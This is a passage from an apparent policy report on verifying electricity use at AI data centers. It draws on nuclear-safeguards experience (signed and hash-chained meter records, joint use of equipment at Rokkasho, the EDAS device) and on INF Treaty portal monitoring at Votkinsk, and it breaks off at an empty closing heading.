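A sensor should sign its data before anyone else can access them. But commercial instruments, including most of those an inspectorate might buy to measure electricity, often have no suitable signing function. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding one after the design is finished has proved expensive and may be impossible. *Rainbox Data Security Device* (Khalsa, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative, a separate box that collects data from any instrument, signs them and passes them on. The team built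 it partly because putting security into each instrument had not always worked well. Such a box could be a cheap way to use a good commercial meter, but it would help only if the meter, the box and the connection between them were all in one tamper-indicating enclosure, because the data are unprotected until they reach the box.

A signature shows who produced a record and that it is unchanged, but the signature stays valid, so someone could present an old record as a new one. Each record therefore needs a sequence number and a time stamp, which the meter signs together with the reading. The IAEA wants the time to come from a trustworthy clock. It also requires authentication of the commands inspectors send to an instrument, including the command to set its clock. Otherwise someone could shift the meter's clock and get correctly signed readings for the wrong hours.

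A hash chain links records by including the fingerprint of each record in the next one. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, describes the idea in connection with blockchains, which are shared databases where each entry carries a time stamp and a mathematical link to earlier entries. An electricity meter would need only the links, because a shared database is for cases where many parties write entries, and the meter writes all of its own.

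### Four readings from one meter

Suppose an independent meter at the 100 MW site described earlier records the energy used every 15 minutes. At a steady 100 MW, each record shows 25 MWh. Between 12:30 and 12:45 the site draws 110 MW, and the host wants to hide this.

Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand. A simplified version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new reading in tenths of a megawatt-hour, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. If the fingerprint before noon was 500 and the new reading is 25 megawatt-hours, or 250 tenths, then 31 × 500 + 250 = 15,750, and the new fingerprint is 795.

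| Record | Interval | Energy (MWh) | Total since noon (MWh) | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,001 | 12:00–12:15 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 795 |
| 4,002 | 12:15–12:30 | 25.1 | 50.1 | 968 |
| 4,003 | 12:30–12:45 | 27.5 | 77.6 | 373 |
| 4,004 | 12:45–13:00 | 25.0 | 102.6 | 846 |

The meter signs every line.

Suppose the host changes the third reading from 27.5 to 25.0. The signature no longer fits the record, and the host can't make a new one without the private key. The chain also breaks, because the third record's fingerprint becomes 348 instead of 373 and the next one becomes 71 instead of 846. The inspector can therefore tell that record 4,003 is not what the meter sent. A transmission fault could also have corrupted the record, so the inspector next compares it with the copy in the meter's own memory. At 96 records a day, the meter would need to keep 8,640 records to cover a 90-day gap between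 visits, which takes very little storage.

If the host drops the third record, the numbers jump from 4,002 to 4,004, and the fingerprint 846 doesn't follow from 968. The running total also reveals the missing reading. It rises by 52.5 MWh between the records on either side of the gap, and the later record accounts for 25.0 MWh of that, so the missing reading was 27.5 MWh. The host would do better to drop every record from 12:30 onwards, because the chain can't reveal that records are missing from its end. The inspector would know only that readings had stopped.

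The third record arrives at six in the evening, five hours after its time stamp. Its signature is valid and its place in the chain is correct, so the inspector can accept the reading despite the delay. The IAEA reviews the technical condition of its remotely monitored instruments every day but allows delays of up to three working days, so it would find a five-hour delay unremarkable. An agreement on data centers would have to specify how late a reading may be before the host must explain the delay.

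In a replay, the host sends a copy of yesterday's record for 12:30 to 12:45, which shows an unsuspicious 25.0. This time the signature is valid, because the meter did sign that record. But the record has the number 3,907 and yesterday's date, and its fingerprint doesn't fit between those of the records now before and after it.

The signatures and record numbers would catch most of this without a chain. The chain is mainly useful if someone obtains the private key later. They could then sign a false version of record 4,003, but they would also have to redo every record after it, and the new fingerprints would not match those the inspectorate already held. The toy version would not stop them, because changing the fourth reading to 102.5 brings its fingerprint back to 846. With a real hash function, finding a replacement that gives the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice.

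The chain might also help when a host refuses to send its power readings abroad. The meter could transmit only the latest fingerprint each day and keep the readings on site until the inspectors' next visit. The inspectors would then check that the stored readings produce the fingerprints they already have, so the host could not alter the readings without being detected.

### The life of an instrument

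All these checks rely on the meter itself reporting accurately. If someone altered its software before installation, it could produce false readings with valid signatures. The 2017 Sandia team therefore looked at every stage of an instrument's life, from the first list of requirements to disposal.

Haddal and colleagues rate the use of safeguards equipment as potentially high risk because it works inside the operator's facility, whereas most equipment is fairly safe while in use because its owner controls who gets near it. Buying safeguards equipment is also risky. When an instrument is made for only a few inspectorates, a supplier or an insider at the manufacturer would know whom an alteration would affect. An inspectorate would be harder to target if it bought common commercial meters and chose at random which to install.

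The study recommends asking at the design stage what a device must not be able to do. For example, if software has switched off a wireless connection, software can switch it on again. For delivery, the study suggests collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer and comparing the software's fingerprint with one that the inspectorate has received by another route, such as post or telephone. Testing may not reveal tampering, because an altered instrument could behave normally until someone triggers the hidden function. Old instruments are also worth guarding until they are destroyed, because an adversary could study them to learn about the ones still in service.

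Haddal and colleagues write that they knew little about how the IAEA manufactures, transports and disposes of its equipment. The risks they describe are therefore general, and they don't claim to have found a weakness in any particular instrument. They also note that authorisation can take several years, and that an instrument may lack the protection it needs five or ten years later. An electricity meter meant to outlast several generations of AI chips would face the same problem.

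More recently, researchers have tried to detect altered instruments from their behaviour. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's list *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* includes papers from December 2025 and January 2026 on differential fuzz testing of sensors. In this method, engineers give the same large set of random or unusual inputs to two systems that should behave alike and look for differences. Inspectors might use it to compare an installed electricity meter with a trusted, identical meter from their own store.

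### Authentic but incomplete data

Even an untampered meter with an unbroken chain of signed records measures only what reaches its sensor. Baldwin writes that before relying on a reading from his fuel detectors, an inspector would have to know, among other things, which fuel assembly was in the instrument, whether it was in the right position, and whether anything nearby was adding to the radiation or blocking it. Cryptography can't establish any of this, so he proposes additional instruments to identify the fuel and confirm its position.

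At the data center, all four records could show 25.0 MWh, with every signature and fingerprint correct, while a hidden cable delivered another 10 MW. The site would have used 110 MWh but the records would add up to 100, even though no one had tampered with the inspectors' equipment. To find the difference, the inspectors would need other evidence, such as the cable routes or the heat leaving the building.

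Baldwin also recommends leaving an instrument switched on between measurements and, when the natural signal is weak, giving it an artificial one to check that it still responds. Inspectors could do something similar with a load bank, a large heater that engineers use to test power supplies. If they switched on 1 MW at times the host couldn't predict, the meter reading should rise by about one percent each time. They would have to repeat the test often enough to distinguish the rise from normal changes in the site's power use. If the rise never appeared, they would have reason to suspect that the meter was no longer measuring the real supply, though the test would not detect power arriving through a second cable.

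## What goes wrong when inspectors and operators share equipment?

A nuclear plant's operator already measures much of what inspectors want to know, because it has to run the plant and keep accounts. The IAEA can install its own instruments next to the operator's, or share an instrument or its data with the operator, an arrangement it calls joint use. An inspectorate for AI data centers would have the same choice, because the utility already has a billing meter on the supply.

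### Why share at all

In 1969, at West Valley in New York, the IAEA inspected a reprocessing plant for the first time. Such plants dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover the plutonium. The IAEA relied almost entirely on the operator's instruments, and its inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and wrote down the readings. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) concludes from this experience that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

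Large automated plants make it difficult to give inspectors their own detectors. Nobody can enter many of the rooms once radioactive material is inside, so a second set has to be included in the plant's original design. Tolk and Zendel call sharing "the only viable solution" for meeting the IAEA's goals at such plants. Sharing can save the agency money, reduce people's exposure to radiation, and give inspectors data they could not get with separate equipment. The operator has fewer foreign devices to work around. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, add that the number of plants under safeguards is growing faster than the agency's budget.

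States also have a legal argument for sharing equipment. Paragraph 31 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, requires the agency to make full use of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material and to avoid duplicating its work. A state can cite this paragraph when it objects to a duplicate instrument. The agency can reply with paragraph 7, which requires the state to have such a system but also requires the agency to verify the system's findings with independent measurements.

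If an agreement on data centers copied the rule against duplication, the host could argue that the billing meter made a second meter unnecessary. Negotiators who want an independent electricity meter should write it into the text as an exception.

### The terms of joint use

Tolk and Zendel's main worry about joint use is that people may doubt the agency's conclusions if the operator helped produce the data. The data are also harder to authenticate, and the extra protection may cost more than sharing equipment saves.

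The operator also learns how the instrument performs. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, an operator who can see the trigger signal can experiment to find which movements the sensor misses. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the signal disguised. An operator with access to live data also knows when an instrument has failed and could move something during the failure.

The IAEA therefore attaches conditions to sharing equipment. The deputy director general in charge of safeguards must approve each arrangement. The agency wants to be involved while the plant and the instrument are still being designed, and assessors must look for weaknesses in the shared set-up as well as in the instrument. The equipment stays under the IAEA's seal or a common seal, and the operator can't access it unless an inspector is present. Only the agency may install software updates. IAEA guidance (2014) adds that authentication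 should not cost more than the sharing is expected to save.

These conditions can be a nuisance for an honest operator. If a sealed instrument fails at night, the plant's technicians can't open it, even if they know how to fix it. The operator may have to wait for data from equipment it helped to pay for, and may never see some of it. Operators ask "Why don't you trust us?", and the agency answers that such trust would often let operators alter the evidence. Tolk and Zendel add that only the IAEA's Director General could order this level of trust. Without that order, staff must treat the operator as a potential adversary, however well they get on with the people at the plant.

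Inspectors can still use data from equipment they don't trust as a check on consistency. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, which operated from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings from the paper charts that recorded conditions in 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that these records helped resolve discrepancies several times. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but forging them would have meant coordinating false entries on many recorders by hand. A utility's digital records would be much easier to falsify consistently.

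### The Rokkasho plant

The hardest test of joint use so far has been the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, owned by Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL). It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The Karlsruhe plant recovered about 300 kg of plutonium from 30 tonnes of spent fuel, and at that rate Rokkasho would recover about 8 tonnes a year. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so an error of 0.1% in a year's plutonium accounts could hide a bomb's worth.

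According to Ehinger and Johnson, it was clear from the start that measurements alone could not reliably detect such a loss. The agency also needed evidence that the plant was running as declared, and it ended up with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

From 1988 to 1992, LASCAR, a forum of more than 50 experts paid for largely by Japan, discussed how to inspect a plant of this size. It preferred independent instruments but thought that limits on money and space would sometimes force inspectors to use the operator's, with proper authentication. Ehinger and Johnson write that joint use turned out to be "a difficult and expensive endeavor". Most of the systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly.

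Early involvement, one of the IAEA's own conditions, did not solve the problem. The agency received preliminary design information very early, but JNFL's contracts made the design hard to change, and the agency could not yet say what it needed. An inspectorate for data centers could avoid this by having a standard specification for its meter before the first negotiation.

The parties agreed on different arrangements for different equipment. Just under 100 of the plant's tanks and other vessels mattered for safeguards. Gauges on these vessels blow air through narrow tubes that dip into the liquid, and the pressure shows the liquid's depth and density. On the 12 most important vessels, the IAEA and the Japanese government's inspectors have their own gauges, which measured volume to within 0.05 percent during commissioning. On 80 others, they receive a copy of the signal from the operator's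 gauges.

Even the 12 separate gauges connect to tubes inside the operator's vessels. A blocked or altered tube could give a false pressure to a working gauge, so extra sensors check the airflow on the two most critical tanks. An independent electricity meter would have a similar weakness if it took its signals from the utility's transformers.

The parties had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring drums of low-activity waste, but they dropped the idea because they couldn't justify the cost of authenticating the system. Inspectors instead choose drums at random and remeasure them with their own gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes a drum. This is a sensible way to check a declaration about stored objects, but it would not work for electricity, which can't be measured again after it is used.

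Inspectors also share the operator's network of tubes, which carries sample containers through the plant at 20 metres a second. The inspectors installed their own sensors along the route to track each container and time its trip. If someone stopped a container to swap its contents, it should arrive late.

JNFL seems happier with the result than Ehinger and Johnson are. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), an account from JNFL and the American arm of the French company Orano, describes splitting the operator's signals as the plant's established way of giving inspectors the information they need. It says that building inspection requirements into the process design was meant to reduce installation and maintenance costs. Ehinger and Johnson also count the cost of authentication, and think it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment.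 They strongly recommend that the operator, the state and the agency each have independent systems wherever possible, but accept that lack of space will always force some sharing.

The IAEA and Japan still plan to use equipment jointly. Chew, Nakajima and colleagues describe extensive joint-use systems planned for J-MOX, a fuel plant on the same site. Each system will belong to the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards office or JNFL.

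Talks about safeguards at Rokkasho began in 1988, safeguards started on 31 March 2006, and the IAEA approved an integrated approach for the plant on 4 June 2008. Companies build AI data centers in a small fraction of that time. If the inspectorate had to negotiate separately at each site over which instruments to share, the chips could be obsolete before the talks ended.

### Sharing with another inspectorate

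The IAEA also shares equipment with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors in the European Union. Under their original arrangements, IAEA inspectors either observed Euratom's inspectors or worked in a team with them. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes the effort this wasted. The IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in 1990 and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

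On 28 April 1992 IAEA Director General Hans Blix and Euratom's commissioner signed the New Partnership Approach. Its principle was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each organisation could still reach its own conclusions. The two organisations would share instruments, laboratories, research and training. Two months later Blix told the IAEA's board that he assumed its members would accept a genuine partnership but would not accept the agency delegating its safeguards tasks to its partners.

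At ordinary power reactors, Euratom could install and remove sealed surveillance units. The units carried devices that indicated their location, so the IAEA could check where Euratom had put them. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg.

The IAEA's inspection effort in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed. But Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, report that effort also fell at a German plant that made uranium fuel, from 450 person-days a year to 65.

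The arrangement worked because Euratom was a second inspectorate with more than 30 years of experience that answered to a European body, not to the government whose plants it inspected. A national energy regulator would be a much weaker partner for monitoring data centers if its government owned the grid. Two rival powers might do better to share instruments and inspectors with a body that neither controls.

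### Scales and signal copies

Enrichment plants handle uranium hexafluoride in large cylinders, and inspectors need to know how much each one weighs. Multiplying the mass of uranium by its enrichment gives the amount of uranium-235, so a scale that reads one percent low hides one percent of the uranium-235. Operators have scales for their own accounts, but the IAEA has its own weighing equipment, built around load cells, which turn the force of a weight into an electrical signal. Finch and colleagues ask whether this technology could be used when cylinders are weighed on the operator's equipment. They favour sharing first where the data are unlikely to be sensitive, such as at plants that pack spent fuel for burial.

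Inspectors could also leave the operator's scale alone and copy its signal. Sandia National Laboratories developed a device for this, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), and tested it with Euratom and the European Commission's research centre. EDAS is a box on the cable between the operator's instrument and computer. It copies every byte and adds a time stamp, its own identity number and a packet number. It then signs and encrypts the copy and sends it to the inspectors' computer.

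*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes what each side required. Operators wanted a box that could never affect their own signal, even if it lost power, and that inspectors could never use to send commands. They also wanted to be able to bypass it at any time, for any reason. Inspectors wanted an accurate, complete, authentic and confidential copy of the signal, with enough context to interpret it.

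Some of these requirements conflict. A computer that receives a damaged message can often ask for it again, but a box that only listens can't. The team found that the box could in theory misread a single bit. An error in the last digit of a weight would hardly matter, but a P misread as a Q in a barcode would point to the wrong cylinder. The error never appeared in several months of testing. The bypass is a more serious problem for inspectors, because an operator could disconnect the box for an hour, and the inspectors would see the gap but have only the operator's explanation for it.

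The prototypes passed their other tests, and the team fixed the software bugs it found. Those tests checked whether the box worked, not whether a determined state could defeat it. Thomas and colleagues say an inspectorate might still want its own vulnerability assessment.

The field trial took place at Westinghouse's Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England. One box copied the output of a barcode scanner where cylinders enter and leave, and another copied the weights. The scale sent its reading continuously to a weighing terminal, but the second box sat after that terminal, at a point agreed with the operator. It therefore received a weight only when the plant's system requested one. A false setting in the terminal would have changed the number before the box copied and signed it.

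Inspectors would not be able to tell from a single record whether a cylinder was arriving or leaving, or how full it was. Thomas and colleagues expected that as the same barcodes reappeared, inspectors could compare weights and work out how much uranium the plant was processing and which cylinders were inside. The researchers recognised that an operator might consider some of this information sensitive.

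*Field trial of the enhanced data authentication system (EDAS)* (2017) presents the device as a possible complement to inspectors' own instruments that could help explain anomalies or serve as a fallback.

### Why the operator has to declare first

In most safeguards checks, the operator declares a quantity and inspectors compare it with their own measurement. Tolk and Zendel say inspectors should not share their measurement until the operator has made the declaration, because an operator who has seen it can exploit measurement error.

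Suppose the 100 MW site described earlier uses 1,000 MWh in ten hours. No two meters agree exactly, so inspectors accept any declaration within 5 MWh of their own reading. If their meter reads 996 MWh, an operator who sees the reading can declare 991, pass the check, and hide 9 MWh. Over ten hours, that is 0.9 MW, enough to run about 640 accelerators if each draws 1.4 kW, as assumed earlier.

An operator who must declare first can't know whether a declaration of 991 MWh will pass. If the inspectors' meter reads 1,004 MWh, the declaration is 13 MWh too low. The risk of lying depends on how much the readings vary. If they follow a normal distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of 2.5 MWh, the chances are as follows.

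| Declared (MWh) | Hidden (MWh) | Chance of passing when declaring first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 95% |
| 997 | 3 | 79% |
| 995 | 5 | 50% |
| 991 | 9 | 5% |

An operator who sees each reading before making a declaration can declare 5 MWh less than the reading. Every declaration would pass, and each would hide 5 MWh on average.

Declaring first makes small lies hard to repeat without failing a check, though it doesn't prevent them. An operator who hid 3 MWh each time would have about a 6 percent chance of passing twelve checks in a row. An honest operator would have only about a 57 percent chance, so inspectors would need to investigate a failed check before treating it as a violation.

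This calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last, which may not be true of an electricity meter. If the inspectors' meter read 996 because its calibration was 0.4 percent low, it would read low next time too. An operator who learned the reading after declaring could then declare 991 for every later 1,000 MWh with little risk of detection. Inspectors could reduce this danger by telling the operator only whether its declaration had passed, and revealing readings only when they disputed a declaration. They could also add up the differences over many checks, because readings that were always 5 MWh above the declaration would be suspicious even if each one passed.

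Keeping the reading from the host also requires encryption. If the host could see the meter's signature, it could use the public key to test plausible readings until one matched. Tolk and Zendel would treat any unencrypted data that leaves the sealed enclosure as already shared.

The rule puts pressure on even an honest operator to report quickly, because inspectors have to wait for its figures. At Rokkasho, inspectors check the material in the process about every ten days, so Ehinger and Johnson want the operator to measure and report as fast as possible. Fast reporting should be easier at a data center, where software can report a day's electricity use a few minutes after midnight.

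### The billing meter as a shared instrument

Inspectors could fit a box like EDAS to the utility's billing meter. It would give them a signed copy of everything the meter reported, so the utility could not revise an old reading without their noticing. But the utility would have the readings as soon as the inspectors did, and a state that owned the utility could pass them to the data center before the declaration was due.

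The inspectors would also have nothing independent to compare the declaration with, because the declared figure and their own copy would come from the same meter. If someone had set that meter to read 10 percent low, both would show 900 MWh instead of 1,000, and the declaration would pass. Having the host declare first is useful only when the inspectors have a measurement that the host can't see or control.

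The inspectorate could instead apply the IAEA's conditions for joint use to the billing meter. It would calibrate and seal the meter, and the utility could no longer open it or update its software without an inspector. The utility would probably object, because if the meter broke, it would have to estimate the bill until an inspector arrived to repair it. At a price of, say, $80 per MWh, a 100 MW site uses $8,000 worth of electricity an hour. The utility would also need the readings for its bills, so the inspectorate could delay access to them but not refuse it.

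Most of the reasons for sharing equipment at Rokkasho are weak at a data center. Reading an electricity meter doesn't expose anyone to radiation, and an extra cabinet takes up little space in an electrical room. A second meter would probably cost less than making the first one trustworthy to both sides. Ehinger and Johnson's advice to keep independent systems wherever possible is therefore easier to follow at a data center than at Rokkasho, the plant that prompted it.

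The host could still take its declared figure from the billing meter and send it to the inspectors before learning what the independent meter had recorded. If the utility had altered its meter to hide 10 MW, the two figures would differ by 100 MWh over ten hours, well above the 5 MWh allowance. The host might then blame the inspectors' meter, so the agreement should specify in advance how the two sides would test both meters and which reference standard they would use.

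## How did American instruments come to stand at the gate of a Soviet missile plant?

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the INF Treaty without an agency like the IAEA, and two rival powers could check each other's data centers the same way. In July 1988 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a town in the Urals that had been closed to foreigners. They set up cameras, sensors and finally a large X-ray machine outside a working missile factory. Getting everything running took almost 21 months, and the X-ray machine caused a dispute that reached both countries' foreign ministers.

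### Two similar missiles

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* is the official American history of these inspections, written for the Pentagon agency that carried them out. Its chapter on the factory gates, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that the Votkinsk plant was a problem because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

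The American government worried that the Soviet Union might hide SS-20 missiles in SS-25 canisters. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and so were the railcars that carried them out of the plant. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25. To tell them apart by that stage, an inspector would have had to detect a 20 cm difference in length inside a closed railcar.

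Soviet negotiators said they intended to keep producing the SS-25, so closing the assembly line was not an option. They proposed that American inspectors at Votkinsk weigh, measure and image any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. The idea of stationing inspectors at a factory gate seems to have come more from the Americans. In the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, an American speaker called it the most unusual part of the treaty and said the American side had particularly insisted on it.

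### What the treaty allowed

This kind of inspection is called portal monitoring, the continuous checking of everything that leaves a site through an agreed exit. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) required the host to maintain a perimeter with one main gate, called the portal. The portal could have no more than one railway line and one road, within 50 metres of each other. Any vehicle that could hold an intermediate-range missile had to leave through it. The host had to declare each large shipment before it reached the portal and state whether it contained a missile. Inspectors could then measure the canister and image its contents, and eight times a year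 they could have a canister opened to look inside.

Outside the fence, the inspectors could put up a few small buildings and install weight sensors, vehicle sensors, cameras and imaging equipment. The host had to provide electricity, water and heating at the inspectors' expense. It could not interfere with the equipment or keep the inspectors away from it.

Inspectors needed few instruments because the treaty required the host to send everything large past them. The Americans also patrolled the fence to check that nothing was leaving another way, and a missile would be hard to get over a fence unnoticed. An agreement on data centers could similarly require all grid power to enter through one metered substation, but patrolling the fence would not reveal a buried power cable.

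The Soviet Union got a matching post at Magna, Utah. The United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one, so the treaty named Hercules Plant Number 1 there, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Each side would lose the right to monitor the other's plant if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled a missile resembling a banned one for 12 consecutive months.

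### From measuring tapes to infrared beams

Colonel Douglas Englund's team of 24 began work at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. In the first weeks, according to FAS, the inspectors slept in a hotel in town and rode a bus 15 km to the plant, where a temporary Soviet building served as their office. On the first day they began patrolling the 4.7 km perimeter and watching every road vehicle and railcar leaving the plant. They measured by hand, with Soviet escorts present, and wrote the results on forms agreed by both governments. At the end of each month they compiled a report in two originals, one for each side.

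In mid-August an American contractor, Hughes Technical Services, began sending staff to run the equipment, and within a month it had 23 people there, including engineers, linguists and cooks. Military officers remained in command.

Soviet engineers prepared the site before the Americans installed anything. According to FAS, they spent thousands of hours digging conduits, pouring concrete and laying cables. In January 1989 ten American cargo flights landed at the nearest large city in temperatures of about minus 39°C, and Soviet crews helped unload them. Soviet crews also built three dormitories and an office building for the inspectors.

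By June 1989 the Americans were using most of the equipment. Loops of wire in the ground detected an approaching vehicle, and traffic lights and barriers controlled its exit. Infrared profilers, rows of lights facing rows of sensors, measured the vehicle as it passed. A computer then calculated whether the vehicle was large enough to hold anything the treaty limited. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna, where Soviet inspectors measured vehicles with a long striped pole.

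The host country supplied the electricity for the inspection equipment, so the Americans brought a backup generator, a fuel tank and batteries to keep it running if the power was interrupted. Without these, the host could have stopped the equipment by cutting the power, which is another reason for an electricity meter to have a backup supply.

### CargoScan and the memorandum

CargoScan was the X-ray machine that would let inspectors see the second stage inside a closed canister. A cable pulled the railcar past a fixed beam about a centimetre wide, and the machine built up the picture slice by slice. Each pixel covered 7.2 mm of the railcar's length, so the 20 cm difference between the two second stages came to about 28 pixels.

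The treaty had given the host six months to ensure that a permanent monitoring system could be set up. But FAS reports that a year after the treaty took effect, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings. The Americans then had to bring in the equipment and test it for performance and safety. Finally, Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the operating procedures before scanning could begin.

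Until then, the Americans could only measure railcars from outside and open eight canisters a year. If, for illustration, 80 missiles left the plant in a year and ten were SS-20s in the wrong canisters, eight random openings would find at least one of the ten about 67 percent of the time. If only one were an SS-20, the chance would be 10 percent. The openings might deter large-scale cheating but would probably miss cheating that involved only a few missiles, which is why Washington wanted a machine that could check every missile.

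The two governments settled the technical details in the treaty's joint Special Verification Commission, which met in Geneva from June 1988. It had no neutral chairman and no power to impose a decision. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that none of the American-Soviet treaties created an independent organisation to judge disputes. Each side analysed the data and decided for itself whether the other was complying.

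The gates at Votkinsk and Magna were a major topic in the commission's 18 months of talks, which produced a long memorandum that both sides signed on 21 December 1989. The text, FAS's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, lists the inspectors' equipment, often by manufacturer and model. For CargoScan, it specifies the X-ray energy, the beam width and the railcar's speed.

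It also sets out how equipment gets to the site. The inspecting side sends an inventory at least ten days before delivery. The host examines the cargo. If it does so at the airport, both sides then seal the cargo and check the seals together at the plant. Once they have signed a joint inventory, the inspectors may begin "installing and using" the equipment. The host can watch the installation, testing and operation, and must receive the drawings and manuals for each stage before that stage begins.

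If "it is established" that a device can do something unconnected with the treaty, the inspectors must remove it from the country. The clause doesn't specify who establishes this. Either side could therefore claim that a device had passed or failed, and the commission could only help them agree.

The memorandum also simplified some of the checks. At Votkinsk the two sides gave up weighing vehicles, and in exchange the Soviets would open every railcar at least 14 metres long, though not the canister inside. At Magna the Soviet inspectors would have no X-ray machine, but they could look directly at the missile stages that left the plant. The memorandum postponed the use of devices for authenticating data until the two sides had agreed how the devices would work. The Americans could manage without them for a while because they were sitting next to the sensors, unlike the owners of an unattended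 meter.

Soviet engineers had already laid CargoScan's foundation and built a shielding wall and a rail spur. The last major part, the X-ray source, was installed in January 1990. According to FAS, American experts tested the machine and declared it ready.

### The dispute of March 1990

In late February, according to FAS, Soviet officials at the plant raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and cited the treaty and the new memorandum as his authority to use the machine. The Soviets did not accept his argument.

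The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* gives a further reason. The Soviets said that some technical details did not match the memorandum, and they wanted to be sure that the machine would image only as much of the missile as it needed to measure it. That worry may also explain their concern about the tapes, because taped images can be copied and studied later. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors at the gate, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel.

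On 1 March Soviet officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave. The Americans measured the canister by hand, and Peterson then asked for a scan. The Soviets would not move the railcar to CargoScan because they considered the machine not yet ready. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a nearby inspection building while their governments talked, and it stayed there for eight days under constant watch.

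The Soviet guards carried rifles, as they always did with missiles, but never pointed them at anyone. While they waited, the guards put the rifles on the floor and threw a foam football around with the American technicians. Two columnists in *The Washington Post* claimed that the guards had drawn pistols on the technicians, who were unarmed. Lifflander calls this claim hysterical.

Because of the delay, the factory's customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fined it for late deliveries. The Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help to pay.

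On the evening of 9 March the Soviets said they would move the railcar out immediately and that more would follow without scans. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its right to image the missile. He ordered photographs and asked for the canister to be opened under the clause that allowed eight openings a year. The Soviets opened it, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. The missile then left without a scan.

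According to the official history, two more railcars with missiles left later the same day. The Americans measured both by hand and objected, but neither went through CargoScan. The Los Angeles Times says that all three missiles left on Saturday, 10 March. The official history doesn't mention anyone opening the other two canisters, so the Americans probably had only outside measurements to show what was in them. A state that wanted to smuggle out SS-20s would hardly have chosen the two railcars that Washington was watching most closely, but this inference rests only on motive.

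Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times described the letter as probably the highest-level complaint so far about the INF Treaty. The timing was bad for both governments, which were negotiating a larger treaty on long-range weapons. The week before, news had broken that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet-made missiles of a banned type. American conservatives were already using CargoScan's delays to argue that nobody could verify arms treaties.

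The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk instead of waiting for the commission in Geneva. George Look, who represented the American defense secretary on the commission, led one group, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defense industry led the other. The groups spent five days reviewing procedures and technical questions with the people who worked at the gate. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do what the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars. According to Lifflander, the United States called the episode an "ambiguity" in the treaty, not a violation.

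All three accounts of the Soviet objections are American. They can't show how much the objections came from real worries about secrecy and safety, and how much from officials who resented the machine or wanted more time. The settlement suggests that at least some of the worries were real, because procedural changes were enough to resolve them.

Soviet officials had spoken warmly of the arrangement the year before. When the American compound opened in June 1989, the plant's director, V. G. Tolmachev, said that two governments had been "reconstructed here in miniature". General Medvedev, head of the Soviet centre for exchanging treaty notifications, said few people would have thought it possible two years earlier. They were speaking at a ceremony, but the dispute doesn't seem to have come from general hostility to the inspectors.

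### Permission to install and permission to operate

The Americans had a strong case for using CargoScan. The treaty let them image missiles, the memorandum named the machine, and Soviet engineers had helped to build the site. But the Soviets controlled the railcars, so they could prevent a scan by refusing to move a railcar into the machine.

An electricity meter would be less exposed to this kind of refusal because, once connected, it measures continuously without the host having to bring it anything. The host would have more power during installation, when part of the supply has to be switched off, and during any repair that requires another shutoff. Even after agreeing to the meter in principle, the host could cause months of delay by objecting to the wiring, the software or the safety certificate.

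Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing the acceptance test into the agreement. They would specify which tests the meter must pass, who attends them and how many days the host has to object. They should also specify what happens if the two sides still disagree. One option is the IAEA's default of wider access until the detailed arrangements are complete.

### What to do while the two sides argue

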